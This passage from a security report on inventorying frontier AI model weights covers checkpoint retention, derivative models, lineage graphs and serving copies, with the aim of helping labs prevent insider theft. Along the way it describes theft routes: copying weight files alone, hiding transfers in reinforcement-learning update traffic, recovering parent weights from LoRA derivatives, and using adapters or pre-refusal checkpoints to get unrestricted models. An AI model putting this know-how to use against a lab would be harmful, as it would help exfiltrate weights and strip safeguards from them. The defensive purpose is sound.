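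| Running average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to make to a weight during training. Adam uses the two averages to smooth out these changes and choose a suitable step size for each weight. The total matches the figure in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), which gives 980 gigabytes for the checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, or 14 bytes per parameter.

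The total also depends on the optimizer. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, with an optimizer called Muon. Muon keeps one running average for most weights instead of two, so a full checkpoint would take about 10 TB if the other parts were the same. The version Moonshot published for download is 959 GB, just under one byte per parameter. Models are also still getting larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang software for running models. At 14 bytes per parameter, its training state would be 39 TB.

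A thief needs only the working weights, which make up 2 TB of Run 12's 14 TB training state. A system like ByteCheckpoint stores the weights and the optimizer state in separate files, so an insider could copy the weight files alone. A network alarm that goes off only when someone moves 14 TB would miss this theft.

The rest of the training state helps a lab continue a run exactly as before, but a thief could probably manage without it. In one test, the Ling team resumed training a smaller Ling model without the optimizer's state and on different data. The loss rose for the first 1,000 steps, which the team attributed to these two changes. A thief who wants to train the model further would probably face a similar delay, which is small compared with a run of months.

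### What remains after 90 days

Suppose Run 12 lasts 90 days and saves its full training state every 30 minutes, an interval that Wan, Liu and colleagues give as typical for remote storage. It makes 48 saves a day and 4,320 in all. How many of them are left at the end depends on the lab's retention rule (1 petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB):

| Retention rule | Checkpoints left | Storage | Full checkpoints deleted |
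|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every save | 4,320 | 60.5 PB | 0 |
| Keep every save for a week, then one a day | 419 | 5.9 PB | 3,901 |
| Keep one a day | 90 | 1.3 PB | 4,230 |
| Keep one a day, weights only | 90 | 0.18 PB | 4,230 |
| Keep the latest three | 3 | 0.04 PB | 4,317 |

A stricter rule leaves fewer copies to guard but more deletions to verify. If the lab keeps only the latest three checkpoints, an insider has about 90 minutes to copy each one before the original is deleted on schedule. The lab then needs to record each deletion in the register. Otherwise, when an unknown file turns up, nobody can tell which versions once existed. Under the weights-only rule, the lab must also record that someone removed the optimizer's files from the 90 remaining checkpoints.

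A lab can record a run's checkpoints in one series entry that gives the run, the saving interval, the retention rule and the storage location. The training software can automatically log each save it completes or deletes. A checkpoint gets its own item number when somebody uses it for something else, such as a branch, a long evaluation or a release. If the rule is one a day and the folder holds 91 checkpoints on day 90, somebody should find out why. The expected number should come from the log of completed saves, because restarts make counting days unreliable.

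Labs may be able to afford the storage to keep most of their checkpoints. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on those models, describes 240 PB of storage on 7,500 servers for pre-training. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so at 14 bytes per parameter its training state would be about 5.7 TB. If Meta had saved and kept a checkpoint every 30 minutes for 54 days, the checkpoints would have taken up about 15 PB, or 6% of the space. Meta's difficulty was speed, because checkpoints were written in bursts that briefly used all the storage system's bandwidth.

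ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files because they "must be preserved for traceability", according to Wan, Han and colleagues. Evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and demand for it then drops. After a set time, the system moves the files from SSDs to cheaper hard disks but leaves their addresses unchanged. Keeping the same addresses is convenient for researchers, but a register that records only addresses would not show that the files had moved to different hardware.

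This policy would be very expensive at a larger scale with the shortest published save intervals. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an older system that typically saved every five minutes. At that rate, Run 12 would make 25,920 saves, and all of them together would take up 363 PB. A lab that saves so often will probably keep most checkpoints briefly and a few for much longer.

Open projects give some idea of how many checkpoints are worth keeping for research. In 2023, EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and LLM360 published 360 for its Amber model. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from the main stages of training OLMo 3. Ten of each Pythia model's checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when a model can do almost nothing, so a checkpoint that interests researchers may have no value to a thief.

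### Copies for evaluation and later training

Checkpoints also spread beyond the training cluster. Over six months, Wan, Han and colleagues counted the times that a job at ByteDance loaded a checkpoint and had to divide it among accelerators in a new way:

| Reason for loading the checkpoint | Times in six months |
|---|---|
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 |
| Starting a later stage of training | 13,080 |
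| Evaluation | 19,844 |

Checkpoints were loaded for evaluation more than ten times as often as for resuming pre-training, so a security team that watches only the training cluster would miss most of these loads. The count covers text, image and video models but excludes loads that kept the original division. The paper does not report how many different checkpoints were involved.

Before ByteCheckpoint, separate jobs at ByteDance downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new one, leaving a second copy of the same weights under different hashes. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the weights as it loads them, so it doesn't need the extra copy. A lab that switches to such a system should still look for rearranged copies left by the old one.

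Evaluation is now close to continuous. The Ling team rebuilt its testing software to check models during training, and reports that it can validate a checkpoint within hours instead of days. A lab that works this way can set a deletion date for each evaluation copy when it creates the copy.

### New weights every few steps

Reinforcement learning creates many more versions of a model, and most of them are never saved to disk. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labs often generate the attempts on a separate group of machines, which need updated weights every few steps so that they don't keep sampling from an old version.

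*Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the timing of such an update for Kimi K2. The trainer used 256 accelerators, and another 128 ran four copies of the model to generate answers. At two bytes per parameter, each copy is about 2 TB, and one update moved 7.9 TB between the two groups in 7.53 seconds. An insider who hid a transfer of weights in this traffic would be hard to spot by volume alone. A fifth copy would add 25% to the volume of each update, but a seventeenth would add only 6%.

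Moonshot's own tool can reach far more machines, updating Kimi K2 across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds, according to *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026). PyPI's *checkpoint-engine is a lightweight, decoupling and efficient weight update middleware* describes a test set-up with 16 accelerators per copy. At that ratio, 2,000 accelerators would hold 125 copies of the latest weights.

Some methods also leave weights in host memory. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports cutting the time to update Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2. To do this, each training process keeps an extra 32 gigabytes of weights in host memory, ready to send. If the weights take one byte each, 32 such pieces add up to a whole model.

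It makes more sense for a lab to register the run as a live series, and list the machines that may receive its weights, than to give each of these versions an item number. With an update every five minutes, a two-week run would produce 4,032 versions, each replacing the one before. The list of machines matters because they can join automatically. In Hao and colleagues' system, a copy that crashes and restarts rejoins at the next update and receives the current weights. The security team can compare the list with the machines that took part in each update, which is a more precise check than measuring the volume of traffic. Any version the lab saves to disk gets its own line in the inventory, like a pre-training checkpoint.

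### Experiments and abandoned runs

Most training jobs are much smaller than Run 12. Wan, Liu and colleagues report that ByteDance's platform recorded 778,135 language model training jobs in three months, more than 8,000 a day. Many probably ended quickly or were repeats of failed jobs, but any of them could have left a checkpoint in somebody's folder.

Many of a lab's small jobs are ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a design to see its effect. Before training its largest model, the Ling team ran nearly a thousand experiments to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights at each step. None used more than 3×10²⁰ operations, less than 1/600,000 of the 2×10²⁶ in Run 12. The team also studied the architecture with over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. Even if all had been the maximum size, their weights would have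 taken up 17 TB at two bytes per weight, little more than one full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model.

A frontier lab could put nearly all such experiments in tier 3, the lowest tier for harm, and register each batch as a single entry. A thief would have little use for the models themselves, although a complete set with its results might show how the lab chose its design.

A large run that the lab abandons needs more care. If engineers stop Run 12 on day 80 because another design looks better, the last checkpoint has already received 89% of the planned compute. It may be more capable than any downloadable model, but no product depends on it and the people who trained it have moved to other work. Nobody would notice if a copy stayed on the cluster for a year. When the lab stops a run of this size, it should therefore either assign a custodian to the remaining checkpoints or delete them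 by a fixed date.

### Which checkpoints are worth stealing

A thief would usually prefer a late checkpoint to an early one, but research on training loss suggests that a checkpoint from the middle of a run may already be quite capable. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the part of the loss that more data can remove is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.3 power of the amount of data. At that rate, the removable loss is about twice its final value after a tenth of the run (10^0.3 ≈ 2.0), but only 23% above it at the halfway point (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability.

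The order of the data matters as well. Ling-1T's main pre-training used 20 trillion tokens in two equal halves, and the Ling team raised the share of mathematics and code from 32% in the first half to 46% in the second. If the shares were constant within each half, the model had trained on only 41% of its mathematics and code tokens by the midpoint. The team then trained it on another 750 billion tokens, partly to teach it to handle longer documents and reason step by step. Someone who stole the checkpoint from just before this last stage would have a model trained on 96% of its pre-training tokens, but would lack the data for the final stage, which may have had a large effect on reasoning relative to its size.

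Several neighbouring checkpoints can be worth more than one. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which lets the weights settle and improves the model. The Ling team kept the rate constant instead and averaged several late checkpoints. To see why this works, take four checkpoints in a row. Call the first one θ, and the changes between each checkpoint and the next a, b and c. The four are then θ, θ + a, θ + a + b and θ + a + b + c, and their average is:

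θ + ¾a + ½b + ¼c

Averaging the checkpoints gives later changes less weight, as a falling learning rate would. The averaged models scored one to two points higher on average than models trained with a falling rate. A thief with the same checkpoints could average them on an ordinary server without any training, so the security team should treat the theft of a series of late checkpoints as more serious than the theft of just one of them.

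Post-training can add a great deal of ability in a short time. In an experiment by LMSYS, 12 hours of reinforcement learning raised Kimi K3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. This is one narrow test, and the training may have drawn out an ability the model already had. Still, a thief would have a reason to want a checkpoint from after reinforcement learning, even if the one from before it used almost as much compute.

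The most dangerous checkpoint may be one saved before the lab trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who steals a released model still has to train away its refusals, but an earlier checkpoint has none to remove. A model straight from pre-training, however, continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a thief would have to train it to be useful. But if the lab teaches reasoning and computer use early in post-training and refusals later, the checkpoint in between has most of the final model's abilities and few of its restrictions. If the lab teaches them together, there may be no such checkpoint unless researchers made one deliberately.

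Such a checkpoint may also get less scrutiny than the released model, because no customer will use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside audits should cover more than a company's public products, since a model can lead to harm even if the company never deploys it externally. The same reasoning applies to how a lab ranks its checkpoints.

An untested checkpoint should start in the same tier as the finished model, or in the tier the lab expects the finished model to reach if the run is still going, and move down only when tests justify it. It should not take its parent's tier, as other untested items do, because the parent of a late checkpoint is an earlier and usually weaker one. For Run 12, the lab could test a checkpoint from every tenth day. If the day 60 checkpoint is in tier 1 and the day 50 checkpoint is not, the lab should put everything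 after day 50 in tier 1, since the change could have come at any point between them. The testers should give each checkpoint some instruction training first, as a thief would, or they may mistake a model that can't yet follow directions for one that lacks the ability being tested.

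## Listing the models made from a model

When a run like Run 12 ends, the lab rarely uses the last checkpoint unchanged. Engineers compress it, train it further for particular jobs and combine it with other versions. Each result is a derivative, a model made by changing another model's weights. Some derivatives take up a few gigabytes and can't run on their own, while others fit on a small drive and can do nearly everything the original can. For a parent with one trillion weights at two bytes each, the sizes are roughly:

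| Operation | What the lab stores | Size | Runs without the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent itself) | Every weight | 2 TB | – |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Every weight, rounded, plus scaling factors | 0.53–0.56 TB | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight, usually a little changed | 2 TB | Yes |
| Adapter, rank 16 | Two thin tables for each table of weights | Up to about 8 GB | No |
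| Merging | A weighted mix of several models | 2 TB | Yes |
| Pruning a seventh of the layers | The weights that remain | 1.7 TB | Yes |
| Stored difference | The change in each weight | 2 TB, or less if compressed | No |

### Quantization

At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the file also needs scaling factors that set the range of those values for each small block of weights. In NVFP4, a format from the chipmaker Nvidia, each block of 16 weights shares one factor, as described in *ReSET* (2026). If each factor takes 8 bits, it adds half a bit per weight, and a file of 10¹² weights takes 10¹² × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or 0.56 TB. In MXFP4, another format, the blocks have 32 weights and the file takes 0.53 TB. Real files are often somewhat larger because developers keep sensitive parts at higher precision.

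Large models lose very little performance from this compression. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source language models, NVFP4 lowered the average benchmark score by 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion parameters and by 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. The family's two smallest models, with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion parameters, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points in a different 4-bit format. Results on small models are therefore a poor guide to how much performance a thief would lose by taking a compressed frontier model.

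Even the 0.6 points may overstate the damage to the stored file, because some of the loss may come from rounding the activations, the working values that the accelerator computes while it runs the model. When the K2-Horizon team rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, the large model's average on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points. With the same 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations it fell by 0.07, and with 16-bit activations it rose by 0.75, which is probably noise. The team released the version with 4-bit activations because it runs faster, but a thief who cared more about quality could run the same weights with higher-precision activations.

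These benchmarks use short texts, and small errors may build up when a model reasons at length. But quantization methods are improving. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes training quantized models to imitate their 16-bit parents, which brought several of Nvidia's Nemotron models back to nearly their original accuracy. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports cutting the average accuracy gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the conversion settings can matter as much as the choice between the two formats, so a register should record how engineers quantized a model as well as the number of bits.

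A thief can copy a model quantized to 4.5 bits per weight in 28% of the time the 16-bit version would take, and get nearly the same model. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a quantized version. One release can also add several items to the list. For example, the K2-Horizon team published its models in 8-bit, NVFP4 and other reduced forms.

### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so the lab ends up with a complete second model. The adjustments are usually small. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and found a typical change of 9.4% relative to the size of the weights. In eight fine-tuned models from another project, the typical change was about 0.09%. Anyone who takes such a model has practically all of the parent, plus whatever the lab added.

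An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when combined with the base model. In the most popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original table of weights W stays fixed and training adjusts two thin tables, B and A. The combined model uses:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. If all of the trillion weights were in tables of this shape, an adapter covering every table would hold 3.9 billion numbers and take up 7.8 GB. The share is larger for smaller tables (1.6% at 2,048 by 2,048), but engineers often adapt only some of the layers, which makes the adapter smaller.

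An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, so a thief can't run it without that model. However, an engineer can add BA to W once and save the result as a 2 TB model that runs on its own. The register should list the adapter file and the combined model separately because the consequences would be very different if either were stolen.

Adapters still need a tier for harm. An adapter that removes refusals would be of little use to an outsider but useful to somebody who had already copied the released model. The entry should therefore give the tier of the combined model and name the item the adapter needs.

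### Merging, pruning and stored differences

Merging mixes the weights of models with the same shape, for example 60% of one and 40% of another. Developers use it to combine skills without more training. A merged model's entry should give each parent's item number and share.

If nobody recorded the shares, the lab may be able to estimate them from the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on Monarch-7B, a public merge whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from small samples of each model's weights. It can only choose among parents the user suggests, so it works best for a lab that already has a nearly complete list.

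Pruning removes parts of a model, such as whole layers or some of the hidden units within each layer. Removing four of the 28 equal layers in a 2 TB model leaves about 1.7 TB. Pruning can damage a model badly. In Ritch's sample, three models with narrower layers behaved less like their parents than unrelated models from different labs behave like each other.

Developers therefore often train a pruned model afterwards, which can hide where it came from. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model and then training the result through distillation, on other models' outputs. Ritch measures the distance between two models' weights on a scale from 0 to about 1.57, the value for unrelated models:

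| Derivative | Distance from parent |
|---|---|
| 8-bit version | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned models (median of 59) | 0.14 |
| Merged models (median of 32 comparisons) | 0.15 |
| 4-bit version | 0.26 |
| 3-bit version | 0.53 |
| Models with pruned layers (median of 3) | 1.06 |
| Models after long further pre-training (median of 9) | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.565 |

The distance measures how easy the link is to detect, not how much ability remains. A 4-bit version is further from its parent than a typical fine-tuned model is, but it may do the same work almost as well. For models at the bottom of the table, the lab would learn almost nothing by comparing weights this way, so staff have to record the parent when they make the model.

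A lab can also save space by storing only the weight-by-weight difference between two versions. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a storage system that removes duplication between related models. Suppose a lab has ten fine-tuned versions of a 2 TB model and can compress each difference to 4 bits per weight. Storing all ten in full would take 20 TB, while storing the parent and the ten differences would take 7 TB.

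A difference can't be run by itself, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model recovers the parent, exactly if the compression was lossless and approximately if it wasn't. The register should therefore list a difference stored next to its fine-tuned model as a copy of the parent in two pieces.

### Versions without refusal training

Labs have a good reason to make versions that do not refuse harmful requests. If a model declines to answer a question about pathogens, testers learn little about what information it can provide. Researchers use the term "helpful-only" for a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

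Appendix 3.4 of the European code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues says that evaluation teams should get, as appropriate, the model versions with "the fewest safety mitigations", including a helpful-only version "if it exists". A signatory doesn't have to make a helpful-only version, but it must consider the security risks of giving evaluators this access and protect the model accordingly.

Other parts of the code are likely to lead labs to make more derivatives. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and fine-tuning is one of the methods listed. A team that follows this advice might train the helpful-only version on biology problems, which could make it more dangerous than anything the lab plans to release. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so these versions may exist for a month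 or more each time.

In most cases, independent external evaluators must also test the model and should have adequate access to it. The weights can stay where they are if evaluators connect remotely, but if the lab sends them the weights, the register needs to record a location and custodian outside the company.

A lab could store a helpful-only version as a complete 2 TB model or as an adapter of less than 8 GB. The adapter is easier to lock away but also much easier to copy, and it would turn any stolen copy of its base model into an unrestricted one.

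### Recovering a parent from its derivatives

A lab might restrict access to a pre-trained model but give more staff access to versions it has trained to refuse harmful requests. This protects the original model less than it seems to, because an attacker who obtains one of these versions can train away the refusals and, in some cases, recover the original weights.

In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered a parent model's weights from a group of models fine-tuned from it with LoRA and saved as complete models. Five derivatives each were enough to recover an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used 12 derivatives from one kind of fine-tuning and eight from another that trains a model to give answers people prefer. The recovered model's replies were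 very similar to the original's.

The method works only if all the derivatives come from the same parent and the changes to them are as simple as those LoRA makes. The researchers did not test it on fully fine-tuned models, which they expected to be the hardest case. They also knew of no major model that its developer had released in several versions aligned using LoRA. An insider at a lab, however, might find a dozen such versions in one folder.

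They knew of no defence, but suggested that changing the training might raise the number of derivatives an attacker needs. Later papers have broken some methods of disguising weights in other settings. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) broke a published scheme for releasing altered weights, and recovered most of the original values for at most $0.22 of computing per model. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) defeated several protections for fine-tuned models whose base model is public. A lab's base model is not public, but some insiders can read it.

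A lab can reduce the risk by keeping adapters as separate files, which contain none of the parent's weights, and combining them with the base only when it runs them. If it saves complete models, it should treat a group of LoRA derivatives stored in one place as a possible copy of their parent. The parent's custodian should know who can read the whole group.

### Families on public hubs

No frontier lab publishes a record of which of its models were made from which, so the best evidence on how derivatives accumulate comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It had 3.27 million models on 23 November 2026, according to Ritch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million. One of its examples is the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had grown to 147 models over five generations. The base model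 had 18 direct derivatives: 13 quantized versions and five fine-tuned ones. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own.

This pattern is typical. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that 99.41% of quantized models on the site had no recorded derivatives. People prefer to build on the full-precision version. Model families also tend to be deeper for language models than for image models, and more than 5% of language models are at least five steps from the original.

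The records of these families are poor:

- Fewer than 30% of the models in the atlas study named a parent. Some had no parent to name because their developers had trained them from scratch, so the share of missing labels is smaller than the remaining 70%.
- *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models and found that around 60% had no description or an uninformative one. From a manual check of 500 descriptions, its researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. Many named only the original base model.
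- The text of a derivative's own description named the right base in 54% of 2,055 test cases in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026).
- *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to filter out parent fields that contained a generic name, a path on somebody's own computer or the name of the model itself.

Estimates conflict on how many models have any description. According to the atlas study, more than 60% have none, while Laufer and colleagues found one for 67%. The two groups may have treated nearly empty descriptions differently, since the shortest one Laufer and colleagues counted has 11 characters.

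Existing parent labels are usually close to the truth. Ritch checked 101 labels against the weights and found only two that named an apparently unrelated model. In several other cases, the weights were much closer to a near relative of the named parent. For example, eight models were labeled as derived from Qwen3-1.7B but had almost the same weights as its pre-trained version. This matters little on a public site, but in a lab the same mistake could lead someone to confuse a model trained to refuse with one that was not.

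Information also disappears over the generations. On average, a derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have text marked as automatically generated. The licence changes in about 15% of parent-derivative pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Of 33,870 models listed as a source for others, 1,612 had been deleted from the site, and the removal of one version of Stable Diffusion broke 3,038 references.

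Researchers can infer some of the missing parents. The atlas team predicted them from the weights and upload dates, and got 79–85% right in three model families. Much of that accuracy depended on assumptions about how people use the site. Without the assumption that quantized models have no derivatives, accuracy in the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

A closed lab has advantages over a public site. It can require registration, log each training job automatically and compare all the weights stored on its machines. It also has fewer original models, and its staff can ask each other what a file is. The percentages from Hugging Face are therefore not estimates of how bad a lab's records are.

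The habits behind them probably carry over, because researchers at a lab are also busy, copy old settings files and think of most experiments as temporary. Rules on who may use a model could lapse in its derivatives much as licences do. A lab may be harder to map than a public site. If it trains its quantized models further, it can no longer assume that they have no derivatives. A dishonest insider also has a reason to hide a model's origin, while most people on a public site do not.

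### A lineage graph with a gap

A lineage graph records which model staff made from which. Suppose the lab has registered 12 items from Run 12, including the 4-bit model 0417 and its parent 0398:

| Item | Description | Made from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0381 | Model at the end of pre-training | Run 12 | 2 TB |
| 0390 | Helpful-only version for evaluation | 0381 | 2 TB |
| 0394 | Version fine-tuned for biology tests | 0390 | 2 TB |
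| 0398 | Released assistant | 0381 | 2 TB |
| 0405 | Pruned assistant | 0398 | 1.7 TB |
| 0411 | Adapter for drafting contracts | 0398 | 8 GB |
| 0412 | Assistant with the adapter built in | 0398, 0411 | 2 TB |
| 0417 | 4-bit assistant | 0398 | 0.56 TB |
| 0420 | Assistant fine-tuned for programming | 0398 | 2 TB |
| 0422 | Stored difference between 0420 and 0398 | 0398, 0420 | 0.5 TB |
| 0426 | Merge for contracts and programming | 0412, 0420 | 2 TB |
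| 0429 | 4-bit version of the merge | 0426 | 0.56 TB |

The security team can use the "made from" column to find everything that descends from a given item. If it learns that the training data for 0420 contained a customer's secrets, it can follow the entries to 0422, 0426 and 0429. If somebody copies 0422 and 0420, the team can see that 0398 is at risk too.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether refusal training makes the model worse at programming. She fine-tunes 0390 on programming problems and saves the result in her own folder. The test should take two days, so she doesn't register the new model. It does well, and a colleague mixes it in equal shares with 0412 and 0420 to make 0426. The registration form accepts only item numbers, and her model has none, so he lists only 0412 and 0420 as parents.

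A search for the descendants of 0390 now finds only 0394 and misses the experiment, the merge and the merge's 4-bit version. When the evaluation ends, the lab deletes 0390 and 0394 and records that nothing from the helpful-only branch remains. But the experiment is still in the researcher's folder, and a third of 0426 comes from it. If customers find that 0429 agrees to requests it should refuse, the engineers will look for the fault in two parents that had refusal training.

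The usual checks would not reveal the gap. The hash of 0426 matches its entry because nobody has changed the file since registration. A comparison of weights correctly confirms that it descends from 0412 and 0420. If the team estimates each parent's share of the merge, it may notice that the two recorded parents don't fully account for the weights. But Bin Adil and Aamir found that when they left a model's true parent off the list of candidates, their tool assigned 44% of the mix to a grandparent instead. Here, the missing third might appear to come from 0390 or 0381.

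If the colleague remembers that the shares were equal, the lab can approximate the missing model by multiplying the weights of 0426 by three and subtracting those of 0412 and 0420. An insider with those three items could do the same, even after the lab found and deleted the researcher's copy. If the colleague has forgotten or left, the best remaining clue is a resemblance to 0390, which the team can look for only if it kept 0390's weight fingerprint after deleting that model.

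## Copies in serving systems, caches and accelerator memory

A lab that releases a model has to put the model's weights on every machine that serves users. Item 0398, the released assistant from Run 12, takes up 2 TB. Suppose the lab quantizes it to 8 bits per weight for its main service and registers the 1 TB result as item 0431. This adds one line to the lineage graph, but within a day the lab may have 20,000 copies of item 0431, nearly all of them made automatically.

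### From the master file to an answer

The lab keeps the master file in its central storage. A release program copies it to an object store (a service for holding large files) in each region where the lab runs the model, so that machines in Frankfurt don't have to fetch a terabyte from Oregon.

Each server downloads the weights and a container image, a package containing the serving software and everything it needs to run. Engineers usually keep the two separate because the software changes more often. If somebody packs the weights into the image for convenience, every system that stores that image also stores a copy of the model, and far more staff may have access to those systems than to the weights' usual storage.

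The host often saves the weights on its own drive so that it can restart quickly. The serving program reads them into host memory and sends them to the accelerators. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights are loaded once, at start-up, and then stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. The accelerators read them to produce each token but never change them, and only the answer goes back to the user.

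On a host with eight accelerators, each holds about an eighth of the model, or 125 GB. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 183 GB of usable memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Eight of them have 1,464 GB in total, which leaves 464 GB for working values.

If the serving program crashes, the operating system may write the program's memory to a file, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the fault. The dump can contain any weights that were in memory at the time, and some companies automatically send dumps to a central debugging system. Nvidia's tools can also save the contents of accelerator memory. A search for known hashes would miss these files because the weights in them are mixed with other data.

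Engineers also make copies by hand. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to reduce this.

| Place | What it holds | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | The master file | Until staff delete it |
| Regional object store | The whole model | Until the lab retires the release there |
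| Container image | Normally no weights, but sometimes the whole model | Until staff delete the image everywhere |
| Host drive | The whole model | Until a program clears the cache |
| Host memory | All or part of the model | Until other data replaces it or the power goes off |
| Accelerator memory | About an eighth of the model on each accelerator | While the service runs, and sometimes after |
| Crash dump | Whatever was in memory | Until staff or a cleanup program delete it |
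| Developer's machine | Often a smaller, quantized version | Until the developer deletes it |

### One hour in a large fleet

Suppose the lab serves item 0431 on 80,000 accelerators, with eight accelerators and one loaded copy per host. It then has 10,000 loaded copies across 10,000 hosts. If every host also keeps the files on its drive, there are 10,000 more copies. The operating system may leave the files in spare host memory after loading them, which could add as many as 10,000 more.

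The count depends on how the lab arranges its machines. If it spread each copy over a rack of 72 accelerators, the same fleet would hold only 1,111 loaded copies.

It also changes quickly. If each host restarts once a week on average, about 60 restart every hour, and updates and changes in demand affect many more. One hour might go like this:

| Time | Event | Loaded copies | Copies on host drives |
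|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Normal service | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12:10 | A software update restarts 500 hosts | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 12:20 | Those hosts reload the model from their drives | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12:35 | Demand falls, and 2,000 hosts switch to another model | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 12:45 | A cleanup program clears the drives of 1,000 of them | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 13:00 | The lab adds 300 rented hosts | 8,300 | 9,300 |

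There are 1,700 fewer loaded copies and 700 fewer stored copies than at noon, and none of these changes is suspicious. A security team that compared only the totals could easily miss one stolen copy. It would also miss the 1,000 hosts that now serve another model but still have item 0431 on their drives. If the other model is less sensitive, more people may be able to log in to those hosts. The team therefore has to compare the hosts that should have item 0431 with the hosts that do.

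### Whether loaded weights belong on the register

The registry in the European code covers stored weights, so it includes a host's disk cache even if the cache lasts only a day. A signatory should keep that cache encrypted and decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It should also protect weights in use with confidential computing "as appropriate".

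One reason to list loaded copies in the register is that some hosts load weights straight from the object store and keep nothing on their drives, so a register of stored copies would omit them. A loaded copy may also be easier to steal than the one on disk, because the accelerators need the decrypted values. There is a reasonable case against listing loaded copies, since they come and go by the minute, vanish when the power goes off, and are mostly on hosts that the register already lists because of their disk caches.

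The lab should therefore register loaded copies, but in one entry for the fleet instead of 10,000 separate entries. The entry would name the groups of hosts that may load item 0431, the people who can log in to them, the custodian and the log that records each load. If the files are encrypted and a central server issues the key, that server's log provides a good list of the hosts that could have decrypted the model. The lab then has to decide which machines it can trust with the key.

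### Confidential computing and attestation

Normally, whoever administers a machine can read its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this, keeping the program and its data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the administrator can't read. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what software it is running and in what state. It lets someone elsewhere check the machine before sending it anything secret.

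Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on Nvidia's H100, partly by intercepting messages between the software and the chip, because Nvidia publishes few details. Using such a system to load item 0431 would involve six steps:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate software environment whose memory it encrypts with a key that the host's administrator never receives.
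2. The accelerator checks that Nvidia signed its internal software and then switches to confidential mode.
3. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for encrypting the data that passes between them.
4. The processor signs a measurement of the software in the virtual machine, similar to a hash. The accelerator signs a report on its own state with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip during manufacture.
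5. The lab's key server checks both signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the key for the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator over the encrypted link.

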